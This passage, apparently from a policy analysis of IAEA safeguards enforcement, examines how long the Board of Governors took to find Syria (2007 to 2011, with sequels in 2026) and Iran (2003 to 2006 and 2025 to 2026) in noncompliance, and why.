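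The evidence about the cooling system is perhaps the most persuasive in the report, because the inspectors could test Syria's explanation. Syria said that the pumps at the site supplied river water to a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres to the east. Before the bombing, the pumping system was not connected to that plant. Pipes ran from the river to the building and back to a point downstream, as they would for a reactor, and the pumps could move enough water to remove 25 megawatts of heat. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a large new pipe to the treatment plant. The pumps were also running when the inspectors visited, which did not fit the claim that the area lacked electricity.

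The samples were less conclusive. The secretariat judged from the shape and distribution of the uranium particles that they were unlikely to have come from missiles, but it could not establish their source. The graphite particles were too small to test for the purity that a reactor needs, and the types of steel also had non-nuclear uses. Syria's purchases of barite, the shielding mineral, were suspicious mainly because its accounts conflicted. It told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria's atomic energy agency stopped the deliveries after the strike.

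No single piece of this evidence would have proved much alone, but a reactor explained all of it, while a missile building did not explain the pipes, the uranium or the layout. The secretariat concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It defended this kind of reasoning in a footnote, writing that the agency had recognised since the early years of comprehensive safeguards that absolute proof was impossible and that it had to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information.

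Hibbs reported in *The IAEA and Syria* (2011) that the agency's safeguards experts were virtually certain, and that cautious IAEA lawyers had added the words "very likely". Either level of confidence is more than the rules seem to require. "Very likely" is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities, which Carlson recommends, and much higher than being unable to verify.

Most of the evidence was also old by then. The inspectors took their samples and examined the pumps in June 2008, and the secretariat had told the Board about the uranium by the end of that year. The images of the building dated from before the strike or from the weeks after it. The secretariat used the next two and a half years to corroborate the American material, rule out Syria's explanations and document its refusals. That work strengthened the conclusion, but not all of it seems to have been necessary.

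### Two Directors General

Amano took over from ElBaradei on 1 December 2009, 585 days into the investigation, and reported a conclusion 539 days later.

Hibbs (2011), in *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council*, wrote from Vienna that Amano gave Syria about a year to resolve the matter, which was "a lot of time in this business". Amano had only narrowly been elected director general, against the opposition of developing countries, some of which wanted a confrontation with him. He also had reason to be cautious about American intelligence, because the United States had gone to war with Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. During that year his staff looked for other sources, including French satellite radar data, to check the information the United States had given them. The dates fit this account, since Amano wrote to Syria's foreign minister to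 ask for prompt access on 18 November 2010, 352 days after he took office.

| Period | Length | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2007 to 25 April 2008 | 232 days | Governments kept their evidence from the agency |
| 25 April to June 2008 | about 2 months | The agency had to arrange a visit |
| June 2008 to November 2009 | about 17 months | Syria refused further access, and ElBaradei kept asking |
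| December 2009 to 18 November 2010 | 352 days | Amano gave Syria time and sought corroboration |
| 18 November 2010 to 24 May 2011 | 187 days | Syria answered a last request without granting access, and the secretariat completed its assessment |
| 24 May to 9 June 2011 | 16 days | The Board considered the report and voted |

The division is rough, because Syria obstructed the investigation from the inspectors' visit in June 2008 until the secretariat's report in May 2011. If Syria had cooperated, the secretariat could have finished in months, as it did in Libya. But it was clear by 2009 at the latest that Syria was refusing to cooperate, and from then on the length of the delay depended largely on how long the Director General was willing to wait.

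The change of Director General probably affected how the case ended more than how fast it moved. Amano was willing to state a conclusion without new access, which ElBaradei had not done. But Syria's record of refusals was shorter when ElBaradei left, and he might have reached the same conclusion had he stayed until 2011. Both men avoided a special inspection, and Heinonen ran the investigation under both until August 2010.

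### The vote of 9 June 2011

Two days after Amano's report, Syria wrote to him that it was "ready to fully cooperate". According to a Western official quoted by Crail, Syria disputed the secretariat's assessment at a technical briefing on 2 June but offered no evidence of its own. Thirteen states sponsored a resolution finding Syria in noncompliance and reporting it to the Security Council. The Board adopted the resolution by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela voted against. The abstainers included Brazil, India and South Africa, which all held seats on the Security Council at the time.

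Some of the abstaining governments objected that "very likely" was not definitive. "The legal basis was fragile," one of their diplomats told Crail. But the safeguards rules do not require that much certainty, and requiring it would reward states that, like Syria, make certainty impossible by destroying evidence. Former officials agreed, though, that acting on the agency's "best assessment" was new for the Board. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official, welcomed it as an important precedent. Pellaud called it a new tool, but a weaker one than a clear determination of noncompliance.

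Abstaining governments were also uneasy that the agency had relied on intelligence from other states, although they did not directly dispute its technical findings. This was a reasonable worry after Iraq, but it applies mostly to the images of the building's interior, which came from governments. Without them the secretariat would still have had its own samples, its inspectors' observations of the pumps, commercial images and the radar image it had obtained. That evidence would have made a weaker case for a reactor, but still a better one than Syria's case for a missile building. Hibbs thought the more basic problem was that many non-aligned governments no longer trusted the secretariat on verification at all.

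Russia argued that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". Davies replied, in effect, that Syria had committed "one of the most serious safeguards violations possible", and other supporters of the resolution said that the agency's credibility was at stake after years of defiance. Whether Syria had broken its agreement did not depend on whether the reactor still existed, and under Article XII.C of the Statute the Board is to report noncompliance without first deciding whether it threatens peace. Russia's argument was about what the Security Council should do next, and even some supporters of the resolution had doubts about that.

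The timing made agreement harder. NATO was bombing Libya, Syria was violently suppressing protests, and the day before the vote European governments circulated a draft Security Council resolution condemning it. One non-aligned ambassador told Hibbs that the nuclear resolution was "meant to further the goal of regime change". The sponsors considered a milder text that would find noncompliance without an immediate report to the Security Council, but dropped it when they learned it would win over only one more country. The Security Council took no action on the report, as Hibbs had predicted.

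### What inspectors found after Assad fell

The case then made no progress for more than a decade. In 2024, Bashar al-Assad's government let inspectors take samples at the three related locations. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) reported that inspectors found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them, some of which suggested that uranium ore concentrate had been converted into uranium oxide. So a visit to these sites could still produce evidence 16 years after the agency first asked to see them, which weakens one of the arguments against a special inspection.

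Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new government promised the IAEA unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency about a site that Syria had never declared. Rafael Grossi, the Director General since 2019, went there with inspectors in August. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes Grossi as saying that they had to "tear down walls" to reach it.

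Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency judged "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reported that the agency also confirmed its earlier view that the reactor was gas-cooled and graphite-moderated. The agency said it was now "able to establish" that the former government had failed to declare the reactor, the plant that made its fuel and the place where that fuel was stored.

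On 9 September 2026, more than 15 years after its original finding, the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in noncompliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia proposed the resolution. In the 2011 debate, Egypt's ambassador had criticised the agency's handling of the case, and Jordan had abstained in the vote.

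The secretariat's 2011 judgment was therefore right about both the building and the kind of reactor inside it. The abstainers' doubts about "very likely" turned out to be unfounded in this case, and the extra certainty the secretariat gained by waiting did not persuade them. Still, one correct conclusion does not show that inference from images and samples will always be reliable, and the governments that remembered Iraq were not foolish to hesitate.

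The agency had missed the reactor's fuel. The original allegation was that the reactor was nearly complete but contained no nuclear material yet, so any fuel already made had to be somewhere else. In 2011 the secretariat warned that the uranium particles increased its concern about undeclared material, but it could not follow this up because it had too little information to assess the three related locations. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the agency now links one of them to uranium conversion or fuel fabrication and another to planned reprocessing, the step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. This seems to weaken Russia's argument that the threat ended when the building was destroyed, although natural uranium metal cannot be used directly in a weapon and Syria had no reactor left to put it in.

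Other governments seem to have known about some of the hidden material before the agency did. Israel had been watching a store called "Site 99" for about two years, and had discussed it with the United States for more than a year, before Washington brought in the IAEA, according to Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026). Officials said the site held yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and leftovers from the reactor project. In *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, Stricker and Sharawi (2026) considered it unclear whether Site 99 was among the places Grossi visited. If it was, the agency again had to wait for intelligence, and for longer than in 2007 and 2008.

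The Board closed the case with several questions unanswered. Britain supported the resolution but asked for further reports on where the material had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). North Korea's part in the project also remains unexplained (Pescali, 2026, *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*). Grossi said that the reactor was of a type very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and suggested to AFP that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea (*Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, 2026).

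## Iran, 2003 to 2005: why the Board waited after the secretariat had reported

The Board voted to find Iran in noncompliance 684 days after the secretariat reported, although the secretariat had listed the breaches in detail and Iran had admitted most of them. On Syria, the Board voted 16 days after the secretariat reached its conclusion.

### What the inspectors found

At its press conference in August 2002, the Iranian opposition group named a large underground site at Natanz and a plant at Arak for making heavy water, which some reactors need. ElBaradei asked Iran's vice president about both sites in September, and they planned a visit for October, but ElBaradei did not get there until 21 February 2003.

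At Natanz, Iran showed him a nearly finished pilot plant for enriching uranium and a far larger plant still under construction. Both would use centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Bombs need a much higher share of this isotope than power reactors do. According to the IAEA's first written report, of June 2003, Iran said it had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in the pilot plant. It planned more than 50,000 centrifuges for the larger plant.

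Building these plants in secret was not necessarily a breach, because Iran was still under the old version of Code 3.1, which let a state build a plant before declaring it. Iran emphasized this in a rebuttal that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). The rebuttal quoted the British governor, who had told the Board in March 2003 that Iran would have had to declare the enrichment plant sooner if it had accepted the new version earlier.

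Iran had clearly broken its safeguards agreement by importing about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without telling the IAEA. It acknowledged the import in February 2003, only after the supplier country had confirmed it. Iran said it had thought such a small amount did not need to be reported. The secretariat replied that the clause Iran relied on dealt only with advance notice of larger imports.

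Inspectors then noticed that one of the imported cylinders of uranium hexafluoride was lighter than it should have been. Iran said 1.9 kilograms of gas had leaked through faulty valves. The agency also wanted to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran said it had made centrifuge parts but had never tested them with uranium. Iran at first refused access, then showed inspectors part of the workshop in March and the rest in May. Inspectors took samples in August and found particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. In October Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop.

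By then the Board had set a deadline. On 12 September 2003 it gave Iran until the end of October to remedy its failures and cooperate fully, and called on it to suspend enrichment. It also asked ElBaradei for a report in November that would let it draw "definitive conclusions", as the IAEA's draft of that report records. In the IAEA's final version, of 10 November, ElBaradei listed the breaches found since his August report:

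- Iran had tested centrifuges with imported uranium hexafluoride in 1999 and 2002, and had enriched uranium in the process, without reporting it.
- It had imported uranium metal in 1994 and used it in secret experiments with enrichment by laser.
- It had converted uranium into several other compounds, including uranium hexafluoride, without reporting the products or the waste.
- It had irradiated uranium in its research reactor in Tehran and separated a small amount of plutonium from it.
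- It had withheld design information on the workshop and laboratories where it did this work.
- It had failed "on many occasions" to cooperate, through concealment.

Iran's centrifuge programme was 18 years old and its laser programme was 12. ElBaradei noted that most of the breaches involved limited quantities of material but concerned enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive steps in making nuclear fuel. He wrote that there was "no evidence" so far of a link to a weapons programme. Because of Iran's past concealment, he expected to need some time before he could conclude that its nuclear programme was entirely peaceful.

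### The Board accepted the facts in 2003

The Board responded to ElBaradei's November 2003 report in 16 days, as fast as it would later act on Syria. In its resolution of 26 November 2003, it "strongly deplores" Iran's "past failures and breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, but it did not call them noncompliance. It made that finding 668 days later, in September 2005, citing the breaches in ElBaradei's 2003 report.

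So a lack of evidence about those breaches cannot explain the wait. Iran's record on them had improved in the meantime, and in the preamble to its 2005 resolution the Board noted the "good progress" that ElBaradei had reported in Iran's correction of them (IAEA 2005).

Inspectors still had serious questions after November 2003, including some about the enriched particles, and a government might reasonably have wanted the answers before voting. The answers could have revealed further breaches, but they were never likely to undo the ones Iran had admitted. When the Board did make its finding, many of those questions were still open.

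The Board adopted six resolutions on Iran between ElBaradei's report and the finding of noncompliance. It urged Iran to correct its failures, ratify an additional protocol and suspend enrichment, but none of the six resolutions included that finding.

### The bargain of October 2003

On 21 October 2003, ten days before the Board's deadline, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany agreed a joint statement with Iran in Tehran. Kerr reported in *With Deadline Looming, European Foreign Ministers Strike Deal* that the agreement ended weeks of speculation over whether Iran would meet the IAEA's demands. Iran agreed to cooperate fully with the agency, to sign an additional protocol and apply it even before ratifying it, and to suspend enrichment and reprocessing voluntarily (UK Parliament, *Tehran Declaration*, 2003). The ministers said that if Iran did all this, and ElBaradei confirmed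 it, the "immediate situation" should be "resolved by the IAEA Board".

The ministers did not explicitly promise to keep the case away from the Security Council, but governments took their statement as such a promise. Goldschmidt (2005), in *Decision Time on Iran*, called it "in effect" a quid pro quo in which Iran would suspend and the Board would hold off its report to the Council. The Congressional Research Service also attributes the Board's restraint to this agreement. Shortly before the Board met that November, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn cited diplomats who said Iran might escape a finding of noncompliance because it had given way on key demands.

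The three governments wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, which the safeguards agreement did not require. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, explained in his preface to the UK Foreign Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2005) that the NPT does not specifically prohibit enrichment or reprocessing, and that a state may do both for peaceful purposes. The Board could therefore insist that Iran declare its material and admit inspectors, but it could only ask Iran to stop enriching. Straw argued that a negotiated settlement would give stronger guarantees of Iran's future behaviour than an imposed one.

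This gave the three governments a reason to postpone the finding for as long as the talks lasted. Under Article XII.C a finding obliges the Board to report the case to the Council, so making one would have taken away what Iran was getting in return for the suspension. It would also have used up the Europeans' main threat, which they had good reason to keep in reserve, at least while Iran kept its side of the bargain.

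Iran only partly kept its promise to suspend enrichment work. In November 2003 it told ElBaradei that it would freeze work at Natanz, produce no feed material for enrichment and import no enrichment equipment. The Congressional Research Service says Iran continued some enrichment-related activities. In September 2004 the Board asked Iran to stop all such activities immediately, but Iran went on producing uranium hexafluoride until 22 November, according to the preamble of the Board's resolution of 29 November (IAEA (2004)).

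The second agreement was tighter. In the UK Parliament's *Paris Agreement* (2004), dated 15 November 2004, Iran and the three governments listed what Iran would suspend, including:

- making or importing centrifuges and their parts
- assembling, installing, testing or running centrifuges
- any work to separate plutonium
- all tests and production at any uranium conversion plant.

Iran promised to keep up the suspension while the two sides negotiated a long-term settlement. In return, the European Union would resume talks on a trade agreement, and the Europeans would support opening negotiations on Iran's entry into the World Trade Organization. The Europeans recognised that the suspension was voluntary and "not a legal obligation".

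One clause of the Paris Agreement made it easier for the Board to leave the question of Iran alone. In it, the three governments said they would now support ElBaradei in reporting on Iran "as he considers appropriate". Until then, the Board had asked him for a report for almost every meeting and adopted a resolution on it. After November 2004, it adopted no resolution on Iran until August 2005, and in March and June its chair only summed up the discussion.

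In both years Iran made its concessions shortly before a Board meeting that could have gone against it. In 2004 the Board decided not to report Iran after ElBaradei had confirmed the new suspension (Kerr, *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*). An analysis published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that Iran had "once again" conceded just enough, and raised the possibility that it was testing how long it could keep other governments occupied. The pattern partly supports the Europeans, because the threat of a report did move Iran. But the bargain was weak, because Iran could reverse a suspension within days after the Board had spent months waiting.

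### American pressure and the missing word

From 2003, the United States wanted the Board to find Iran in noncompliance, and it argued repeatedly that the Statute obliged the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. It also tried to get the secretariat to start the process by using the word "noncompliance".

The Bush administration pressed for the term "non-compliance" in the secretariat's reports, because the Statute would then appear to send the case to the Council automatically. According to Findlay, the Europeans were opposed, and ElBaradei asked the IAEA's lawyers for advice. After studying the Statute, the different types of safeguards agreement and the earlier cases, they told him that he need not use the word, and that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" all meant the same. He wrote "breaches", although "non-compliance" had been the term in all the earlier cases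 and the Board had followed the Director General in using it. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt calls the choice of word irrelevant, because the Board found Libya in noncompliance without it. By 2018, however, he counted its omission from the November 2003 report, together with the Board's own silence, as a damaging precedent. Both judgments can be right, because the word had no legal effect but its omission made it easier for governments to delay if they already wanted to.

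American pressure may also have made some governments less willing to report Iran to the Security Council. US forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, four weeks after ElBaradei first saw Natanz. Goldschmidt wrote in September 2005 that many Board members were reluctant to report Iran because they feared "a repeat of the dynamic that led to the war in Iraq". These governments could accept that Iran had broken its agreement and still worry about how Washington would use a finding. Goldschmidt tried to reassure them that the purpose of a report was not to seek sanctions. He wanted the Council to use its authority to get the inspectors the information and access they lacked.

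### Consensus and the non-aligned states

The Board normally adopted its resolutions on Iran by consensus, so a minority could weaken them by threatening to force a vote. The group most likely to do this was the Non-Aligned Movement, a large association of mostly developing countries. Its members on the Board had generally been more sympathetic to Iran than the Western governments were.

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement had their own interest in the matter. The Board was asking Iran to give up enrichment, which the NPT allows, and developing countries with nuclear plans could imagine receiving the same request. Iran's ambassador, Mohammad Akhondzadeh, appealed to this worry when he told the Board that if Iran gave in, "no other member state will be immune". His speeches are in the IAEA's *Communication dated 28 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Iran's rebuttal of 12 September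 had already included about twenty pages of statements by the movement in an annex.

This resistance seems to have been more to reporting Iran to the Security Council than to finding it in noncompliance. On 14 September 2005 Goldschmidt wrote that there was "no consensus or even a majority" on the Board for reporting Iran. Ten days later 22 governments voted for a finding of noncompliance that postponed the report. The sponsors won the vote by separating the finding from the report, which they could also have proposed in 2003. Nobody knows whether it would have worked then, because three of the governments that would have had to sponsor it were still negotiating with Iran.

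### The restart at Isfahan

The talks broke down in August 2005 over uranium conversion. Conversion turns uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran's conversion plant at Isfahan had been idle since the previous November under the Paris Agreement.

On 5 August, Britain, France and Germany proposed a permanent settlement to Iran, which the IAEA's *E3/EU Proposals for a Long-Term Agreement* (2005) summarises. Iran would receive economic assistance if it gave up making its own nuclear fuel, and it could keep its nuclear power programme. Iran restarted its conversion plant. Akhondzadeh told the Board that the European offer had "effectively nullified the Paris Agreement", because Iran had suspended conversion expecting an agreement that would let it keep its fuel programme.

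The dates do not fit this explanation well. According to Goldschmidt, Iran announced the restart the day before it received the offer, although it may well have known what was coming. A change of government may also have mattered, since Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won the presidential election two months earlier and Iran resumed conversion under his leadership.

On 11 August the Board adopted a resolution calling on Iran to restore the full suspension, and Iran refused. The restart had removed what Goldschmidt called "the only reason" for the three European governments not to report Iran, and they joined the American push to report it. The Board found Iran in noncompliance 44 days after the August resolution.

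Restarting the plant did not break the safeguards agreement. Iran had suspended conversion voluntarily, and Akhondzadeh said that the plant was under full IAEA supervision and its product under IAEA seal. The Board therefore acted when it did because of a restart that Iran was entitled to make in August 2005, but it found Iran in noncompliance for things done before October 2003. Akhondzadeh called it "outrageous" to go back to "old and remedied failures". He was largely right about the reason for the timing, but his legal case was weaker because, as Goldschmidt pointed out, the Statute sets no date after which noncompliance ceases to matter.

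### The vote of 24 September 2005

The three European governments, with American backing, first proposed to report Iran to the Security Council at once. Russia and China opposed this, and the proposal proved too controversial. Kerr describes in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* how the sponsors then softened their text. They also dropped a November deadline for ElBaradei's next report, fearing it would be a "deal breaker" for some governments. The final text kept the finding of noncompliance, a second finding that Iran's concealment raised questions for the Security Council, and a promise that the Board would decide later when to report Iran. The Board reported Iran in February 2006.

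The Board adopted the resolution by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela opposed and 12 countries abstaining. The abstainers were Russia, China, Algeria, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam and Yemen, according to a leaked list that the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, published with the resolution's text. India, Ghana, Peru, Ecuador, Singapore and Argentina were among those that voted in favour. An American official thought it "significant" that Venezuela was the only non-aligned government to oppose the resolution.

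On the leaked list, 16 of the 22 votes in favour came from eleven EU members and from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Under the simple majority rule, opponents could have defeated the finding only if at least 16 of the other 19 governors had voted no. Support from India and the other five gave the finding more authority, but the sponsors could probably have passed it without them. The United States would have had very few reliable votes without the Europeans.

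That makes the split between Washington and the three European capitals the most convincing explanation of the delay. The Board's membership changes from year to year, so the balance of votes in November 2003 may have been somewhat different. The preference for consensus and the resistance of non-aligned states also affected the wording and help explain why the Board put off its report. But both were still present in September 2005, when the Board made the finding anyway.

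### Whether the delay did harm

Goldschmidt has made the strongest case that the delay mattered. The Board's calls for a suspension were not binding, and only the Security Council could make them so. The Council did so in December 2006, and Goldschmidt wrote in 2018 that the "three crucial years" before then had made the situation "practically irreversible". When ElBaradei reported in November 2003, Iran had no working uranium hexafluoride plant or centrifuge plant, and it had not begun to build its heavy-water reactor at Arak. By early 2006, in Goldschmidt's view, no one could compel Iran to go back to that point.

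He does not itemise what Iran had by early 2006, but the IAEA's documents, Kerr and the Congressional Research Service allow a rough comparison.

| Facility | November 2003 | By early 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium conversion plant, Isfahan | Not yet operating, with the first production line about to start up | Had produced uranium hexafluoride in 2004 and had resumed conversion in August 2005 |
| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | Not operating, and frozen from 10 November | Still not operating in September 2005, according to Iran, which announced in January 2006 that it would resume centrifuge research there |
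| Heavy-water reactor, Arak | Construction not started | Iran was going ahead despite repeated requests from the Board to reconsider |

Iran gained most at Isfahan, where it learned to run the plant and made its first uranium hexafluoride, partly during the loosely observed first suspension. Events at Natanz fit Goldschmidt's argument less well. In early 2003 Iran had expected to start up the pilot plant that June and to begin installing centrifuges in the large plant in early 2005. By Iran's own account, the pilot plant was still not working in September 2005. Uranium hexafluoride is of little use for a weapon until centrifuges have enriched it, so the suspension seems to have held back the more dangerous part of the programme. But Iran continued some of its enrichment-related work in the first year, and the full suspension lasted only a little over eight months.

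Waiting also gave the inspectors better access. Iran signed its additional protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ratifying it. By its own count, it had allowed more than 20 visits under the protocol, many at two hours' notice or less, and over 1,300 person-days of inspection since 2003. It also let inspectors into military sites at Kolahdouz, Lavisan-Shian and Parchin. ElBaradei said that Iran's cooperation had "improved appreciably" since October 2003, though Straw called it "mixed and incomplete". According to Goldschmidt, inspectors still did not know in September 2005 where all of the enriched particles came from, what Iran had done with more advanced centrifuge designs it received in 1995, or whether its military had taken part.

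Iran argued that the progress meant a finding was no longer justified. It said that it had corrected its failures and that the agency's latest results confirmed its claim that the enriched particles came from contaminated imported parts. It also stressed that the amounts were small, citing an agency estimate of about 200 milligrams of separated plutonium. That was twice as much as Romania had separated. Corrections matter in deciding how to respond to a breach, but they do not show that none occurred. The Board had found Libya in noncompliance while Libya was handing over its equipment. Iran had also weakened its case for leniency by hiding its work for years and giving inspectors false explanations as late as 2003.

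The later record suggests that an earlier finding might not have stopped Iran. The Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran, and according to the Congressional Research Service, Iran did not comply with most of their demands. Goldschmidt concedes that the Council's sanctions were very limited for almost ten years and did not stop the programme. The Council's first binding resolution also did not include the extra powers for inspectors that ElBaradei had asked for in 2005.

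A rough calculation also supports this conclusion. The Council's first binding measure came fifteen months after the Board's finding. At the same pace, a finding in November 2003 would have led to a binding measure in about February 2005. By then Iran was observing the Paris Agreement and had already suspended enrichment, reprocessing and conversion. The Council's resolutions also required Iran to stop building the heavy-water reactor at Arak, which the agreement did not cover, so that demand would have been new. The other demands would have begun to matter only in August 2005, when Iran would have had to defy the Council to restart Isfahan. Goldschmidt could answer that a government gives up a plant more easily before it works than after, which is plausible and is the best reason to think that the lost time mattered. But Iran might also have refused to suspend anything in 2003 if the Board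 had already been referring its case to the Council.

The Board might have avoided this choice by making the finding in November 2003 and putting off the report, as it did in 2005. An American official told Kerr that how the Board would decide the timing of such a report was an "open legal question". After the 2005 finding, Iran's foreign ministry threatened to stop applying the additional protocol and end the remaining suspension unless the Board corrected the resolution, and a spokesman suggested that Iran might leave the NPT if the case went to the Council. But Iran did not announce that it would stop applying the protocol until after the Board had reported it in February 2006, more than four months after the finding. Iran might therefore have continued some cooperation after a finding without a report in 2003 too, although by 2005 it had already received much of what it could hope to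 get from the bargain.

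## From the finding to the Security Council: Iran in 2005 and 2006, and from 2025 to 2026

Article XII.C requires the Board to report noncompliance to the Security Council. But the Board has twice found Iran in noncompliance and put off the report, for 133 days after the September 2005 finding and for 454 days after the June 2025 finding.

The Board postponed the report by adding a sentence to its June 2025 finding, which said that it "will address the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C". The Board thus accepted that it had to report, but it would need a second vote before sending anything to the Security Council. The sponsors of the September 2005 resolution had included a similar promise because Russia, China and others opposed an immediate report. In 2025 the sponsors themselves wanted the delay.

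### The report of February 2006

In September 2005 the Board gave Iran more time to meet its demands, according to the Congressional Research Service. The demands included suspending all enrichment and allowing access to certain military workshops, neither of which Iran was legally obliged to do. On 3 January 2006 Iran told the agency that it would resume the enrichment research it had suspended. A week later Iran removed the agency's seals from equipment at Natanz and two other sites while inspectors looked on.

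In *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*, Kofi Annan (2006) sent the Security Council the secretariat's briefing on what inspectors saw next. By 30 January, Iran was renovating the pilot plant's gas system, but inspectors had not seen it assemble new centrifuges or feed uranium into any.

The Congressional Research Service says the Board decided to report Iran in response to this restart. As with Isfahan the previous August, the step that prompted the Board to act broke no legal obligation. But by then governments had other reasons for concern. Iran had shown inspectors a 15-page document on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, which the secretariat linked to making nuclear weapon parts, and had refused to give them a copy. At a meeting in January, it also declined to discuss alleged studies of high explosives and of a missile re-entry vehicle.

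The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, and two days later Iran announced that it would stop applying its additional protocol. According to the secretariat's briefing, Iran had until then acted as if the protocol were in force. The 133-day delay between the finding and the report had therefore preserved some access that inspectors lost once the Board reported.

The Council acted in stages. On 29 March its president issued a non-binding statement calling on Iran to take the steps the Board wanted. Resolution 1696, in July, required Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing but imposed no sanctions. Resolution 1737, in December, extended the suspension to heavy-water projects and added sanctions. These included asset freezes and restrictions on sensitive nuclear transfers, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

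Goldschmidt dates the first binding resolution to December 2006, while the Congressional Research Service counts the one in July. July is the better date for measuring response time, because from then on Iran had a legal duty to suspend. The Security Council therefore responded in under six months, and a binding demand came about ten months after the finding, not fifteen. This somewhat strengthens Goldschmidt's complaint about lost time, because at the same pace a finding in November 2003 would have led to a binding demand in about September 2004, when Iran was still producing uranium hexafluoride.

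### Uranium traces and five resolutions without a finding

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. That December the Board closed its inquiry into whether Iran had once worked on nuclear weapons. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019. The Board's second finding of noncompliance was not based on those limits, which were separate from Iran's safeguards agreement.

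It rests on Iran's failure to explain traces of man-made uranium that inspectors found at several places it had never declared. One was Turquzabad. The secretariat concluded that from 2009 to 2018 Iran had kept unknown nuclear material there, or heavily contaminated equipment, or both, and had then moved it somewhere else. The secretariat first reported the possibility of undeclared material in November 2019. The Board adopted five resolutions on the matter before it made a finding:

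- On 19 June 2020 it called on Iran to cooperate fully and give inspectors prompt access to the places they had named.
- On 8 June 2022 it called on Iran to act "on an urgent basis", after a plan to settle the questions by that month had failed.
- On 17 November 2022 it decided that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to act.
- On 5 June 2024 it warned that it might need a comprehensive assessment of the evidence if Iran still did not cooperate.
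- On 21 November 2024 it ordered that assessment.

Iran let inspectors into the places they had named and gave them some information. In 2023 it offered a possible explanation for the material at one site, and the secretariat stopped pursuing that question. Otherwise it maintained that it had declared everything. It suggested that saboteurs might have planted the particles, and in March 2024 it wrote that the agency was relying on inauthentic documents from Israel. In February 2024 Iran corrected its accounts of uranium used in old metal-making experiments, which resolved a discrepancy, but in October it withdrew the correction and reopened the question.

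The Board had better reasons to wait in these years than in the winter of 2003, because this time Iran had not admitted the breaches. But paragraph 19 did not require an admission, and the Board waited another 938 days after the resolution of November 2022 before making a finding.

Grossi delivered the assessment on 31 May 2025. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that these places had been part of a secret, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared material or still had it.

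### The finding and the attacks that began the next day

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, and that the case raised questions for the Security Council. The Statute and the safeguards agreement provide for informing the Council on each of these grounds, but the Board put off doing so. The resolution's sponsors, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, said they hoped Iran would take "this final opportunity" to cooperate.

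Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" and newer centrifuges for its plant at Fordow. It told the agency that the design of the new plant, at Isfahan, was ready for inspectors to examine. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled because Israel began bombing Iran that day. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

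The United States joined the attacks on 22 June and struck three nuclear facilities. The attacks ended on 24 June. Grossi describes what happened to inspections in his June 2026 report to the Board, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency stopped inspections when the bombing began and, for the inspectors' safety, withdrew them all by the end of June 2025. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. In June inspectors returned for three days to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

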